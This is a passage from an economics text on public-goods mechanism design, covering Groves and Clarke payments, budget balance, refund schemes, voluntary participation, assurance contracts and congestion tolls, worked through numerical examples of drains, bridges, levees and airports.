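The town didn't need Flo's Clarke payment of 70, since the neighbours' shares had already covered the cost of the drain. If the 70 goes to waste, their combined gain from the drain falls from 80 to 10.

Putting the money in the town's treasury does not help if the same three people own it. Suppose the town uses the 70 to cut everyone's taxes equally, and Dan gets back 23.33. If he reports −60 instead of −40, the town still builds the drain, but Flo pays 90 and Dan gets back 30. He could report as low as −119 if Eve is honest, and Eve could report as low as −109 if Dan is honest. If both do so, the reports add up to −78 and the town rejects a drain worth building.

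An equal refund distorts reports less in a large group. One driver among 100,000 gets back only a hundred-thousandth of any extra toll revenue. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's *Incentives and Incomplete Information* cites a 1976 result by Green, Kohlberg and Laffont for public goods. When values are normally distributed and the town shares the payments equally, each person's best report approaches the truth as the group grows. In a small group, the town needs a better method than an equal refund.

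### Why no Groves mechanism always balances

The budget balances when the payments collected equal the payments made plus the cost of the project. Since net values already account for the cost shares, the remaining payments must add up to zero.

Take two people who report *r*₁ and *r*₂, and let *W*(*r*₁, *r*₂) be their total reported net value under the efficient decision. A Groves mechanism bills each person *h*ᵢ minus the other's value, so the two bills add up to

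*h*₁(*r*₂) + *h*₂(*r*₁) − *W*(*r*₁, *r*₂).

For this to be zero, the total benefit must split into one term for each person's report:

*W*(*r*₁, *r*₂) = *h*₁(*r*₂) + *h*₂(*r*₁).

Suppose that each net value can be +1 or −1. If the split works, *W*(1, 1) + *W*(−1, −1) equals *h*₁(1) + *h*₂(1) + *h*₁(−1) + *h*₂(−1). Then *W*(1, −1) + *W*(−1, 1) equals the sum of the same four terms, so the two sums of *W* must be equal.

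The two sums are not equal. When both people gain 1, the town builds and the total is 2. When both would lose 1, it doesn't build and the total is 0. The first sum is therefore 2. When they disagree, the total is 0 whether or not the town builds, so the second sum is 0. No choice of *h*₁ and *h*₂ therefore balances the budget in all four cases.

The argument extends to *n* people whose net values can be +1 or −(*n* − 1). Balancing the budget for every combination of reports requires (*n* − 1)*W* to be a sum of terms that each leave out one person's report. Suppose we add up *W* over all combinations, with a minus sign wherever an odd number of people report the low value. If the budget always balanced, this sum would be zero, because changing the report that a term leaves out reverses the term's sign but not its size. But the sum is *n*, since *W* is *n* when everyone reports +1 and zero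 otherwise, so the budget cannot always balance.

If two people's values could only be +1 or −1, the town could balance the budget by building only when both approve and charging nothing extra. This rule is efficient and makes honesty a dominant strategy, though it is not a Groves mechanism. It is no longer efficient if values can lie anywhere between −1 and +1. Only Groves mechanisms then combine efficiency with dominant-strategy honesty, by a theorem of Laffont and Green that Holmström extended, and the four cases above show that no Groves mechanism balances the budget.

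Hellwig's *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (2021) credits Green and Laffont with this impossibility result. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet note that Green and Laffont had proved particular cases by 1976, as they had themselves. They also mention an exception that Groves and Martin Loeb found for certain quadratic preferences.

The party planned by three friends is such an exception because their losses were quadratic. The friends who wanted 20 and 60 guests made Clarke payments of $100 each. The group can return all $200 by giving each friend a twelfth of the squared gap between the other two friends' ideal numbers. The friend who wanted 40 gets 40² ÷ 12 = $133.33, and the others get 20² ÷ 12 = $33.33 each. These refunds always add up to the Clarke payments, and no friend can change their own refund. No formula achieves both for a yes-or-no project.

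### Partial refunds

Any refund that ignores a person's own report leaves honesty a dominant strategy. Ruggiero Cavallo proposed a refund of this kind that also never causes a deficit:

refund to person *i* = (1/*n*) × (the smallest total of Clarke payments that any report from *i* could produce, given the others' reports).

The actual total is at least as large as each of these minimums, so the refunds never exceed the money collected.

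Suppose the people who bid 90, 70 and 40 for the painting were heirs who owned it together, so no outside seller kept the winner's 70. The other two heirs bid 70 and 40, so the total payment would have been at least 40 whatever the top bidder bid. The top bidder's refund is a third of that minimum, or 13.33. The heir who bid 70 also gets 13.33, and the one who bid 40 gets 70/3, or 23.33. The refunds return 50 of the 70.

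Cavallo's rule returns nothing to the neighbours in the drain example. Whatever the others report, each neighbour could have made a report that left nobody pivotal, so the smallest possible total payment is always zero. *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Apt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) proves more generally that, for yes-or-no projects with equal cost shares, no Groves mechanism that avoids deficits can collect less than Clarke's in some cases without collecting more in others. With unequal shares, an improvement is sometimes possible.

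The town could still accept higher payments in some cases in return for lower ones in the worst cases. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, starts from an adjustment term that would balance the budget exactly:

*h*ᵢ = (the sum of the others' net values) + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (the shortfall).

The shortfall is the amount by which the project's total value falls below its cost, or zero if the value covers the cost. The town cannot use it directly because it depends on person *i*'s own report. Guo's rule instead estimates the shortfall by replacing that report with one drawn from the other people's reports. It then estimates the error in that estimate, the error in the correction, and so on. A small extra charge prevents a deficit.

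Guo proves that as a group grows, the share of the maximum total utility that its members are guaranteed to keep approaches 100%. This total includes the money they save if they don't build. For three people, the best possible guarantee is two thirds. The proven bound on the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/log log *n*. Since log log *n* rises from about 1.9 for a thousand people to only 3.0 for a billion, the proof guarantees little for a town of ordinary size.

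The town could also ask only a random sample of residents what the drain is worth and give their Clarke payments to everyone else, who would have no say in the decision. The sample would have no reason to lie and the budget would balance, but the sample might not represent the town. Green and Laffont studied the best sample size for the simple Groves payments, treating every dollar paid out as a loss, and found that it grows no faster than the cube root of the population. In a simulation where the planner initially expected the average net value to be zero, the best sample size for a population of a million was 238.

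### Reporting in turn

People can also reduce one another's payments if they report in turn and hear the earlier reports. Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2008), in *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems*, consider a project that costs 300 and is worth 110, 80 and 110 to three people, A, B and C. The total value equals the cost, so the town builds it. If everyone reports honestly, A and C are both pivotal and pay 10 each on top of their shares.

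If C reports last, C can report 300 instead of 110. This doesn't change the decision or C's own payment, but A is no longer pivotal and pays nothing. If B reports last and reports 300, neither A nor C pays. Apt and Estévez-Fernández prove that there is always a reporting order that removes every payment, because at least one person is not pivotal and can go last.

The drain example shows how much goodwill this requires. If Flo speaks first, Eve second and Dan last, Flo's 250 and Eve's 70 are enough to get the drain built, since no value can be below zero. Eve and Dan can then each say 300 and save Flo her payment of 70. But they would be exaggerating, purely as a favour to Flo, the value of a drain that leaves them worse off. The town would also have to pick a suitable order before it knew what anyone would say.

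Flo could exploit this goodwill. Suppose the drain were worth only 160 to her, so that its total value was 290, less than it would cost to build. She could open by saying 300. Eve and Dan could no longer stop the drain, so they would again say 300 to help her. Flo would pay only her share of 100 and gain 60. If they had answered honestly, she would have owed another 70 and lost 10. Apt and Estévez-Fernández exclude such moves by assuming that people use only reports that would be best if later speakers did not react to them.

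### When large groups make the surplus small

The surplus comes entirely from pivotal people. Hellwig's formulas imply that a person on the winning side of a decision makes a Clarke payment of

|own net value| − |total net value|,

if this is positive, and otherwise pays nothing extra. For Flo, it is 150 − 80 = 70. In a large group the total is usually far greater than any one person's value, so usually nobody pays.

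Hellwig proves that the probability of any surplus at all approaches zero as the group grows, under three conditions:

- no one's value for the project exceeds some fixed maximum;
- the cost of the project is proportional to the number of people;
- people's values are independent draws from the same distribution, once we know any common factor that affects them all, such as the state of the economy.

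The average surplus need not disappear as well. Suppose 10,000 people have net values spread evenly between −$100 and $100. The chance that anyone is pivotal is only about 1.4%, but a near-tie makes thousands of people pivotal, and their payments then total about $83,000 on average. Across all cases, the surplus averages about $1,150, or 12 cents per person. Asking people their values instead of deciding blindly gains about $2,300 on average, so the payments use up about half of the gain. Adding more people would not improve this ratio.

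The surplus is less serious when people's values share a common factor. If the average net value is equally likely to be anywhere between −$10 and $10, near-ties are much rarer. The surplus then averages about $83, while asking people gains about $25,000. If the town already knows that the average is well above or below zero, it has little need to ask. Clarke payments therefore waste little when a large group is deciding something uncertain, unless opinion is very evenly balanced.

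### Paying for the average effect on others

The expected-externality mechanism balances the budget exactly, but requires only Bayesian incentive compatibility. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proposed it, as did Kenneth Arrow. Let *E*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ) be the value that the others would get from the decision, on average over their possible types, if person *i* reports *r*ᵢ and they are honest. Person *i*'s bill is

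*p*ᵢ = (1/(*n* − 1)) × Σ *E*ⱼ(*r*ⱼ) − *E*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ),

where the sum covers everyone else. The group pays each person *E*ᵢ, and the other *n* − 1 people share the cost of that payment equally, so the bills always add up to zero.

A person's report affects only the last term of their bill, which pays them the others' expected value. They therefore have the same incentive to be honest as under a Groves mechanism, but only on average.

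Suppose a bridge would suit Ann but bring traffic past Ben's house. After their shares of the cost, Ann would gain $10 or $60 and Ben would lose $30 or $80, each with probability one half. The town should build only if Ann gains $60 and Ben loses $30.

If Ann reports $60, the bridge costs Ben $30 half the time, so her *E* is −$15. If she reports $10, her *E* is zero. If Ben reports a loss of $30, Ann gains $60 half the time, so his *E* is $30. If he reports a loss of $80, his *E* is zero. Ann pays Ben his *E* minus her own.

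| Ann's gain | Ben's loss | Does the town build? | Ann pays Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | Yes | $45 |
| 60 | 80 | No | $15 |
| 10 | 30 | No | $30 |
| 10 | 80 | No | $0 |

If Ann gains only $10, claiming $60 would add $15 to her bill, whatever Ben reports, in return for a 50% chance of a $10 benefit. If she gains $60, she would pay the extra $15 for a 50% chance of a $60 benefit. She does best to report honestly in both cases, and similar reasoning applies to Ben. But if Ann gains only $10, she loses $15 on average by taking part, so she would stay out if she could.

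Whether the rule gives Ann a reason to report honestly depends on what she believes. If she gains $60 but has heard that Ben's loss is probably large, she may put the chance of a small loss at one in five. An honest report then brings her an expected gain of $12 but requires her to pay an extra $15, so she would rather claim $10. The town would have to know her belief to correct the payment.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet assume in their proof that people learn nothing about anyone else's type from their own, and that everyone knows everyone's beliefs. They call this assumption very restrictive and show that a weaker one is enough when there are finitely many types. They suggest that people might agree on suitable beliefs after looking at preliminary evidence.

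Hellwig considers it highly implausible that a planner would know people's beliefs. Suppose there are more than two people, and their values are drawn independently from a common distribution. Hellwig proves that no single efficient mechanism that treats everyone alike can balance the budget and make honesty best on average for every such distribution. To balance the budget this way, the planner needs to know the actual distribution.

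### Asking for more or less than the others

Ledyard and Groves (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, use a Nash equilibrium instead, so the planner needs no beliefs about people's types. People do not report values. They each ask the government to add an amount *s*ᵢ to what the others have requested, or to subtract it if *s*ᵢ is negative. The government supplies the sum of the requests, *G*. University of Pittsburgh's *Lecture 8* gives the tax on person *i* as

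*T*ᵢ = *qG*/*n* + (γ/2) × [((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (*s*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)² − *z*ᵢ].

Here *q* is the cost per unit and *m*ᵢ is the others' average request. The variance of the others' requests, *z*ᵢ, is the sum of their squared distances from *m*ᵢ, divided by *n* − 2. The positive constant γ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the others' average.

Each person pays an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty for an unusual request, minus an amount that depends only on how much the others disagree with one another. If there are at least three people, the total subtracted equals the total raised by the penalties.

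The penalty gives people different prices for a further unit. When person *i* asks for slightly more, the tax rises at the rate

*q*/*n* + γ × ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (*s*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ).

In equilibrium, each person's benefit from one more unit equals this price, because otherwise they would change their request. The differences between each person's request and the others' average add up to zero across the group, so the penalties cancel when we add up the prices, leaving *q*. The benefits of one more unit therefore add up to its cost, which is Samuelson's rule. If each further unit is worth less to people than the last, the equilibrium amount is efficient.

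We can apply an example from the Pittsburgh lecture to a levee costing $3,000 a metre. At height *G*, a further metre is worth 2 − *G* thousand dollars to Al, 3 − 2*G* to Betty and 4 − *G* to Charlie. With γ = 1, the equilibrium, in thousands of dollars, is as follows.

| | Request | Others' average | Benefit per further metre | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al | 0 m | 0.75 m | $500 | $125 |
| Betty | −0.5 m | 1 m | $0 | $1,250 |
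| Charlie | 2 m | −0.25 m | $2,500 | $3,125 |
| Total | 1.5 m | | $3,000 | $4,500 |

The taxes exactly cover the cost of 1.5 metres. Without the penalty, each person would pay $1,000 per metre. Charlie would want 3 metres and the others only 1, so Charlie would keep requesting more and the others would keep requesting less.

Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, call Nash equilibrium a considerably weaker concept than dominant strategies. Al's best request depends on what the others ask for. To find his equilibrium request on the first try, he would have to know Betty's and Charlie's preferences, which the government doesn't know. According to the Pittsburgh lecture, there may also be several equilibria when utility is not linear in money, and some people may lose by taking part.

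A defender can reply that people need not work out the equilibrium in advance. They can make provisional requests, see the others' average and adjust. Whether this works depends on the penalty. Suppose that in each round, Al, Betty and Charlie each choose the best reply to the others' previous requests:

- At γ = 0.5, the requests generally swing further and further from equilibrium.
- At γ = 1, they converge, but the error eventually shrinks by only about 6.5% a round.
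- At γ = 3, Al's and Charlie's best requests no longer depend on anyone else's. They settle in the first round and Betty settles in the second.

So people could plausibly learn their way to the equilibrium if the government chooses a large enough penalty, but choosing one requires some knowledge of how quickly people's benefits diminish. The penalty also affects how much each person pays. At γ = 3 the levee is still 1.5 metres high, but Charlie's tax falls to about $2,042 and Al's rises to about $1,042. People who look ahead might also make misleading requests in early rounds to influence later ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people reach the equilibrium.

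### What each mechanism secures and gives up

| Mechanism | Incentive to be honest, or equilibrium | Budget | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Groves payments | Honesty is dominant | Deficit when a worthwhile project goes ahead | The town must find a large outside sum |
| Clarke payments | Honesty is dominant | Never a deficit, sometimes a surplus | The surplus must leave the group |
| Clarke payments with equal refunds | Honesty is nearly best in large groups | Balanced | Small groups have reason to lie |
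| Refunds that ignore one's own report | Honesty is dominant | Usually still a surplus | Little or no help for many public projects |
| Clarke payments from a random sample | Honesty is dominant for the sample | Balanced if the others get the money | The decision may be wrong for the whole group |
| Clarke payments with reports in turn | Nash equilibrium, if people rule out some selfish moves | Balanced only in a suitable order | Relies on goodwill that others can exploit |
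| Expected-externality mechanism | Honesty is best on average | Balanced | The planner must know people's beliefs |
| Groves–Ledyard mechanism | Nash equilibrium in requests | Balanced with three or more people | People must know or learn what others will request |

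## Voluntary participation

In the drain example, Dan reported honestly and ended up 40 worse off. Under the expected-externality mechanism, Ann lost $15 on average if the bridge was worth only $10 to her. Both would have done better by staying out, although neither could have gained by lying. Participation is voluntary only if the mechanism leaves no one worse off than if they had stayed out.

How strict a voluntary participation requirement is depends on what happens when someone refuses. We begin with a mild version, in which people know their own types but not other people's, join unless they would lose on average, and can veto the project by refusing. Even this version rules out many efficient projects.

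### Two traders

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider a seller with one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only their own value, and the two values are independent. Each value can lie anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. They prove that no mechanism can then meet all of these conditions:

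- honesty is best on average;
- neither trader expects to lose by taking part;
- the two trade whenever the buyer values the object more, and only then;
- nobody outside puts in money.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between $0 and $100. Under Groves payments, when they trade, the buyer pays the seller's value and the seller receives the buyer's value. If the seller's value is $30 and the buyer's is $70, the buyer pays $30, the seller receives $70, and a mediator has to add $40, which is the whole gain from the trade. The mediator loses an average of $16.67 across all possible pairs, including those who do not trade.

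An entry fee cannot recover this money. A buyer who values the object at almost nothing, or a seller who values it at almost $100, hardly ever trades and so would refuse to pay a fee. The mediator cannot tell these people from the others, so it cannot charge anyone. Other payment rules do not help, because any rule that leads to the same trades and makes honesty the best choice on average must match these payments on average, apart from a fixed sum.

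Without a subsidy, the traders do best by trading only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25, which keeps about 84% of the possible gains. They could do better if the ranges did not overlap. For example, if the seller never valued the object above $40 and the buyer never valued it below $60, a fixed price of $50 would always work.

### Why large groups fail to build

A large group can lose almost all of its potential gains, compared with about a sixth for two traders. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a yes-or-no decision to which everyone must agree. Each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose from a yes, and these values are independent. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group approves an efficient project tends to zero as the group grows. In the standard case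 for public projects, the cost rises in proportion to the number of people, and some people value the project at less than an equal share of the cost.

Suppose each person in a town values a project at 2 or 0 with equal chance, and the project costs 0.8 per person. The average value is 1, so a large town almost surely gains about 0.2 per person by building. The following argument is close to the one Ledyard and Palfrey (1990) give for two types in *Voting and Lottery Drafts as Efficient Public Goods Mechanisms*. Let *Q*₂ and *Q*₀ be the chances that the town builds if a particular person reports 2 or 0, respectively, and let *T*₂ and *T*₀ be that person's average payments in the two cases.

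1. People with value 0 get nothing from the project, so they join only if *T*₀ is zero or less.
2. People with value 2 can claim 0 and expect 2*Q*₀ − *T*₀. Honesty gives them 2*Q*₂ − *T*₂. They will be honest only if *T*₂ is at most 2(*Q*₂ − *Q*₀) + *T*₀, which is at most 2(*Q*₂ − *Q*₀).
3. Half the people have value 2, so the town collects on average at most *Q*₂ − *Q*₀ a head.
4. If *Q* is the overall chance that the town builds, the average cost is 0.8*Q* a head. So *Q* can be at most 1.25 × (*Q*₂ − *Q*₀).
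5. *Q*₂ − *Q*₀ measures how much one report changes the chance of building. If the town builds when at least *m* people report 2, a report matters only when exactly *m* − 1 of the others report 2. In a group of *n*, even the likeliest such number has a probability of only about 0.8/√*n*.

The chance of building is therefore at most about 1/√*n*, or 10% for 100 people and 1% for 10,000.

The true limit is much lower. On average, the town can collect at most 2 for every person with value 2, minus 2 for every person with value 0. The subtraction accounts for the discount that keeps people with value 2 from claiming 0. If 70 people in 100 have value 2, the town can collect 140 − 60 = 80, which just covers the cost. If only 50 do, it can collect nothing. The town can therefore break even only if at least 70% of people have value 2, on average, across the cases in which it builds. In a large group,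 the share with value 2 is nearly always close to half.

| People | Chance that benefits cover the cost | Highest possible chance of building |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 24% |
| 20 | 87% | 9% |
| 50 | 94% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.007% |

In a large group, Clarke's surplus and voluntary payments are both usually small because hardly anyone is pivotal. The town can still fund a drain under Clarke's rule because it sets the cost shares in advance and does not let people refuse them.

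The difficulty disappears if everyone values the project at more than the cost per head. For example, if each person values it at either 1 or 2 and the cost per head is 0.8, everyone would agree to pay 0.8. But Mailath and Postlewaite also give an example in which everyone knows that the project is efficient, yet the probability of approving it still tends to zero as the number of people grows.

It also matters whether people's values are independent. If Ann's value is a clue to Ben's, a planner can in theory add side bets on Ben's report that Ann expects to lose only if she lies about her own value. But these bets may have to be enormous, and the planner would have to know exactly what people believe about one another.

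A more cautious designer does no better at providing public goods. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) studies a profit-seeking firm that prioritizes the cases in which it would earn least. This caution leads to efficient outcomes in auctions. But when the firm serves a large group and the public good has a constant cost per head, it provides the good with appreciable probability only when nearly everyone values it highly.

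### Making everyone pay

Compulsion makes the example easy. Ledyard and Palfrey propose a vote followed by a lottery. In a group of 100, the town builds if at least 40 people vote yes, and then draws 80 people at random to pay 1 each. Everyone's expected bill is 0.8, so people with value 2 expect to gain 1.2 and vote yes, while people with value 0 expect to lose 0.8 and vote no. The decision is efficient, the budget balances, and residents make no payments to one another. Charging everyone 0.8 would work equally well. (The budget-balancing mechanisms of the previous section also rely on compulsion.)

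In a typical group, though, 50 people lose 0.8 each so that the other 50 can gain 1.2 each. The town may prefer to charge those who benefit most. Ledyard and Palfrey show that the more a planner wants to shift the cost to them, the less often the best mechanism produces the good. Making people with value 2 pay more gives them a reason to report 0, and the planner has to discourage this by building less often when many people report low values.

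A yes-or-no vote is enough here only because each person's value must be either 2 or 0. If values could fall anywhere in between, the town would need more information from each person. The town also has to know the two possible values to set the threshold at 40. If it gets them wrong, it may force people to pay for a project they should have rejected.

### Keeping out those who do not pay

Suppose the project is a park that the town can fence. Charging 1.60 to the half of the population that values the park at 2 raises 0.80 per resident, which covers the cost. These people can no longer use the park for free by claiming to value it at 0, and those who do value it at 0 lose nothing by being excluded.

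The fence is more wasteful if the low value is 0.5. Letting everyone in would then produce a gain of 1.25 − 0.8 = 0.45 per person. At a fee of 1.60, only people with value 2 enter, and the gain is 0.2 per person. Keeping the others out saves nothing, since the park is not crowded.

The town can do better by selling two passes. A full pass costs 1.40, and a pass for 40% of days costs 0.20. People with value 0.5 just break even on the cheap pass, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. People with value 2 gain 0.6 from either pass, so they are willing to buy the full one. Revenue is again 0.8 per person, and the gain rises to 0.3. Selling more days on the cheap pass would make it too attractive to people with value 2, and the town would no longer cover its cost.

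A town that knows nothing about the likely values can still use a mechanism that gives people no reason to misstate theirs. The town first offers everyone access at an equal share of the cost. It then removes anyone whose stated value is below that share, recalculates the share for those who remain, and repeats until no one else is removed. Understating cannot lower the share of someone who stays in, and overstating can only make people buy access for more than it is worth to them.

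Suppose a project costs $60, split equally among those who take part, and four people value it at slightly less than $60, $30, $20 and $15 respectively. The first share is $15, so the fourth person drops out. The share rises to $20 and the third drops out, then to $30 and the second drops out. The first person will not pay $60 alone, so the group does not build the project. The four values add up to almost $125, so the group loses a net gain of almost $65.

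Onyeze, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria*, give the general limit for mechanisms of this kind. With *n* people, the loss is at most *H*ₙ − 1 times the cost, where

*H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*.

For four people, the worst-case loss is 1.083 times the cost, which is the $65 in the example. It rises slowly, to 4.2 times the cost for 100 people and 13.4 times for a million. Under mild further conditions, no mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy can guarantee a smaller loss. Without exclusion, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

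Onyeze and colleagues study groups of researchers who share a telescope and bid for its time with artificial credits instead of money. They compare the result with the core, meaning an outcome that no subset of the groups could improve on for all its members by using only its own share of the telescope. If the groups scale their bids so that their credits last, the same limit, *H*ₙ − 1, applies to how far the outcome falls short of the core.

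### Pledges that depend on other pledges

An assurance contract collects pledges and releases everyone from them if the total falls short of a threshold. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, illustrates the idea with the example of a dike. Each resident gains 900 if everyone helps to build it and 950 if the others build it alone. A resident who works on a dike that never gets high enough loses 100. Residents may decline to help because they hope to free ride or fear wasting their effort.

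The contract removes the second reason. If the mayor announces that work will start only if everyone signs, that removes the first reason too, because the dike then depends on every signature. Everyone signing is then a Nash equilibrium, but so is nobody signing, since one signature alone would achieve nothing. With 25 residents there are more than 33 million equilibria, and the town builds the dike in only one of them.

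Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a bonus, which an entrepreneur promises to pay to everyone who signed if the contract fails. Suppose ten people each value a bridge at $100, the price is $80, the bonus is $5, and the contract requires all ten signatures. One person's gains are as follows.

| | All nine others sign | At least one other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $20 | $5 |
| Do not sign | $0 | $0 |

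Signing is now a dominant strategy, so the entrepreneur collects $800 and never has to pay the bonus. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) reports an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

Requiring all ten signatures is risky, since one person who is away or misreads the contract can make it fail. If the contract requires only eight, then in every equilibrium in pure strategies exactly eight people sign and two free ride. Each signer is pivotal, because if they withdrew, the bridge wouldn't be built and they would lose their $20 gain. The two free riders gain $100 each. It is no longer an equilibrium for everyone to refuse, because a lone signer would collect $5. But there are 45 ways to choose the eight, and signing is no longer dominant, since everyone would rather be a free rider. If the entrepreneur can keep non-signers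 off the bridge, signing is dominant whatever the threshold.

These examples assume that the entrepreneur knows what the bridge is worth to people. Tabarrok also considers private values. Each person then signs if their value is above some cutoff *W*, and the entrepreneur's expected revenue, after subtracting any bonuses, is

*W* × *K* × (the chance that exactly *K* people sign),

where *K* is the threshold. All the revenue comes from the chance that every signer is pivotal.

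If values are spread evenly from $0 to $1 and the good costs nothing to produce, the most profitable cutoff is about 50 cents and the best threshold is about half the group. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* shows that profit rises with the square root of the number of people, not in proportion to the number as Tabarrok concluded. With 100 people, the good is worth $50 in total and the contract raises about $2. With 10,000 people, the good is worth $5,000 and the contract raises about $20.

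The contract does much better if values cannot fall below some floor. If they lie between $1 and $2, a price just under $1 raises almost $1 per person. This is the same exception as before, in which everyone would accept an equal share of the cost. An assurance contract is a mechanism that people may decline, so by the revelation principle it cannot exceed the limits in the table for values of 2 and 0. A bonus can make people more confident that others will sign, but it cannot make them reveal values the entrepreneur does not know.

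### Declining the trip but not the toll

A road authority can turn away drivers who do not pay. Anyone who pays the toll therefore prefers the trip, with its toll and delay, to staying at home. But drivers cannot opt out of the toll and keep using the road as it was before.

In the earlier example with one road and optional trips, about 61% of the population gain from the toll after an equal refund, and 39% lose. The losers are the people who keep driving and some of those who give up a trip they valued fairly highly. A majority might vote for this toll, but if everyone had a veto, any loser could block it. As with the drain, compensating people for the losses they report would encourage them to exaggerate.

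The toll lets people choose whether to travel, but the authority still has to impose it, which is why opponents of city charges turn to elections and the courts.

### Who sets up the mechanism?

So far, we have assumed that anyone can stop the project by refusing to join. In practice, the neighbours may build a levee without the person who refused, and it will protect that person just as well. People can then also free ride by staying out of the mechanism.

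Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, study voluntary participation in mechanisms that lead to a Lindahl allocation. Each person pays a personal price per unit of the good, equal to what one more unit is worth to them, and the prices add up to the cost of a unit. Suppose each unit costs 1, and *y* units are worth 2 ln *y* to Ida and 3 ln *y* to Jon. If both join, they buy 5 units, for which Ida pays 2 and Jon pays 3. Jon buys 3 units if Ida stays out, and Ida buys 2 if Jon does.

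| | Gain if both join | Gain from staying out while the other joins |
|---|---|---|
| Ida | 2 ln 5 − 2 = 1.22 | 2 ln 3 = 2.20 |
| Jon | 3 ln 5 − 3 = 1.83 | 3 ln 2 = 2.08 |

When two people can choose whether to join a mechanism, each may prefer to stay out if the other joins. Saijo and Yamato show, for two standard families of preferences, that the cases in which everyone would join become rarer as the group grows and eventually vanish. People have more reason to stay in if they expect many others to follow them out, but the larger the group, the larger the share they must expect to follow before staying in is worthwhile.

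Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, apply the same reasoning to bargaining in general. According to the Coase theorem, people who can make and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson reply that people must first decide whether to take part in the bargaining, and that only those who take part will share the cost.

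For example, suppose ten people would each gain $10 from a project that costs $45. Those who come to a meeting build it if there are at least five of them, and split the cost. In one equilibrium, exactly five people come and pay $9 each, for a net gain of $1 each, while the other five gain $10 each. In another, nobody comes. There is also exactly one equilibrium in which everyone comes with the same positive probability. That probability is about 11%, so they build the project about once in 400 tries.

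Now suppose going to the meeting costs each person $1.50. Five people would no longer come, because each would lose 50 cents. If six or more were coming, any one of them could stay home and still enjoy the project. In the only equilibrium without randomizing, nobody comes, and the group misses a gain of $55 before meeting costs. Dixit and Olson similarly find that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium in their model.

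A serious objection to mechanism design as a cure for free riding is that creating and enforcing the mechanism is itself a public good. Someone has to call the meeting, write the rules, check the reports and collect the bills, and everyone benefits from this work whether or not they help.

Ellingsen and Paltseva discuss two possible replies. The first is that the Coase theorem assumes well-defined property rights, including the right to exclude people, which do not exist for a levee. The second is that Dixit and Olson's game has efficient equilibria, and it is unclear why people who can talk to each other would not coordinate on one.

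*Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) addresses both replies with an example of two families on an island who want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The good cable is the efficient choice, and each family gains 8 if they split the cost equally.

Suppose one family refuses to contribute. The other can buy a cable and then sell access to it, with the two families splitting the value of that access equally. The buyer would gain 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the good cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the poor one, so it buys the poor one. The family that refused gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by cooperating. Buying the good cable together is therefore not an equilibrium, even though the owner can exclude the other family.

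This result depends on the assumption that a family that stays out can ignore all offers until someone has bought the cable, and cannot make an offer of its own in the meantime. Ellingsen and Paltseva accept that the restriction on making offers is debatable. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, they later model contract negotiations and find that all consistent equilibria are efficient when there are only two players. With more than two players and voluntary participation, all consistent equilibria are still inefficient in some situations.

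Okada is more hopeful, arguing that people can renegotiate an inefficient agreement until everyone joins. This would help the ten people at the meeting if they could easily keep meeting, but an agreement about a levee or a cable is hard to renegotiate once someone has built it. In a laboratory test of Dixit and Olson's game, Hong and Lim's *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* (2016) found that people fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts.

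Dixit and Olson themselves outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. A group that cannot get its members to a meeting may also struggle to create an authority that can compel them to attend. Most towns, however, already have a council and a tax office that they can use for each new levee or toll, though residents still have to make sure, unpaid, that the council acts honestly.

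## Large users who can influence the toll

A driver who joins a crowded road delays other people, but an airline that adds a flight at a crowded airport also delays its own planes, so it already has some reason to limit its flights. Running fewer flights may also lower the toll it pays on the rest. The Pigouvian toll for individual drivers accounts for neither effect. Brueckner and Verhoef (2009), in *Manipulable Congestion Tolls*, work out what an airport should charge instead.

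### Delay that an airline causes itself

Suppose two identical airlines share an airport, and each flight earns 300 more than it costs to operate, before congestion. If they operate *F* flights an hour between them, congestion costs each flight *F*². This covers the airline's extra costs and the passengers' lost time, because passengers pay less for a slower trip. Fares do not otherwise depend on the number of flights. The efficient schedule is therefore the one with the largest total profit, counting any toll revenue:

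(300 − *F*²) × *F*.

One more flight earns 300 − *F*² and costs the *F* flights already there 2*F* each. The efficient number satisfies 300 − *F*² − 2*F*² = 0, which gives 10 flights and a total profit of 2,000.

Without a toll, an airline with *f* flights counts only the harm from congestion to its own flights, so it stops adding flights when 300 − *F*² − 2*fF* = 0. Each of the two airlines has half the flights, so this becomes 300 − 2*F*² = 0. Together they operate 12.2 flights and earn 1,837. If every flight had a different owner, owners would keep adding flights until congestion offset the entire 300, which would happen at 17.3 flights and leave no profit.

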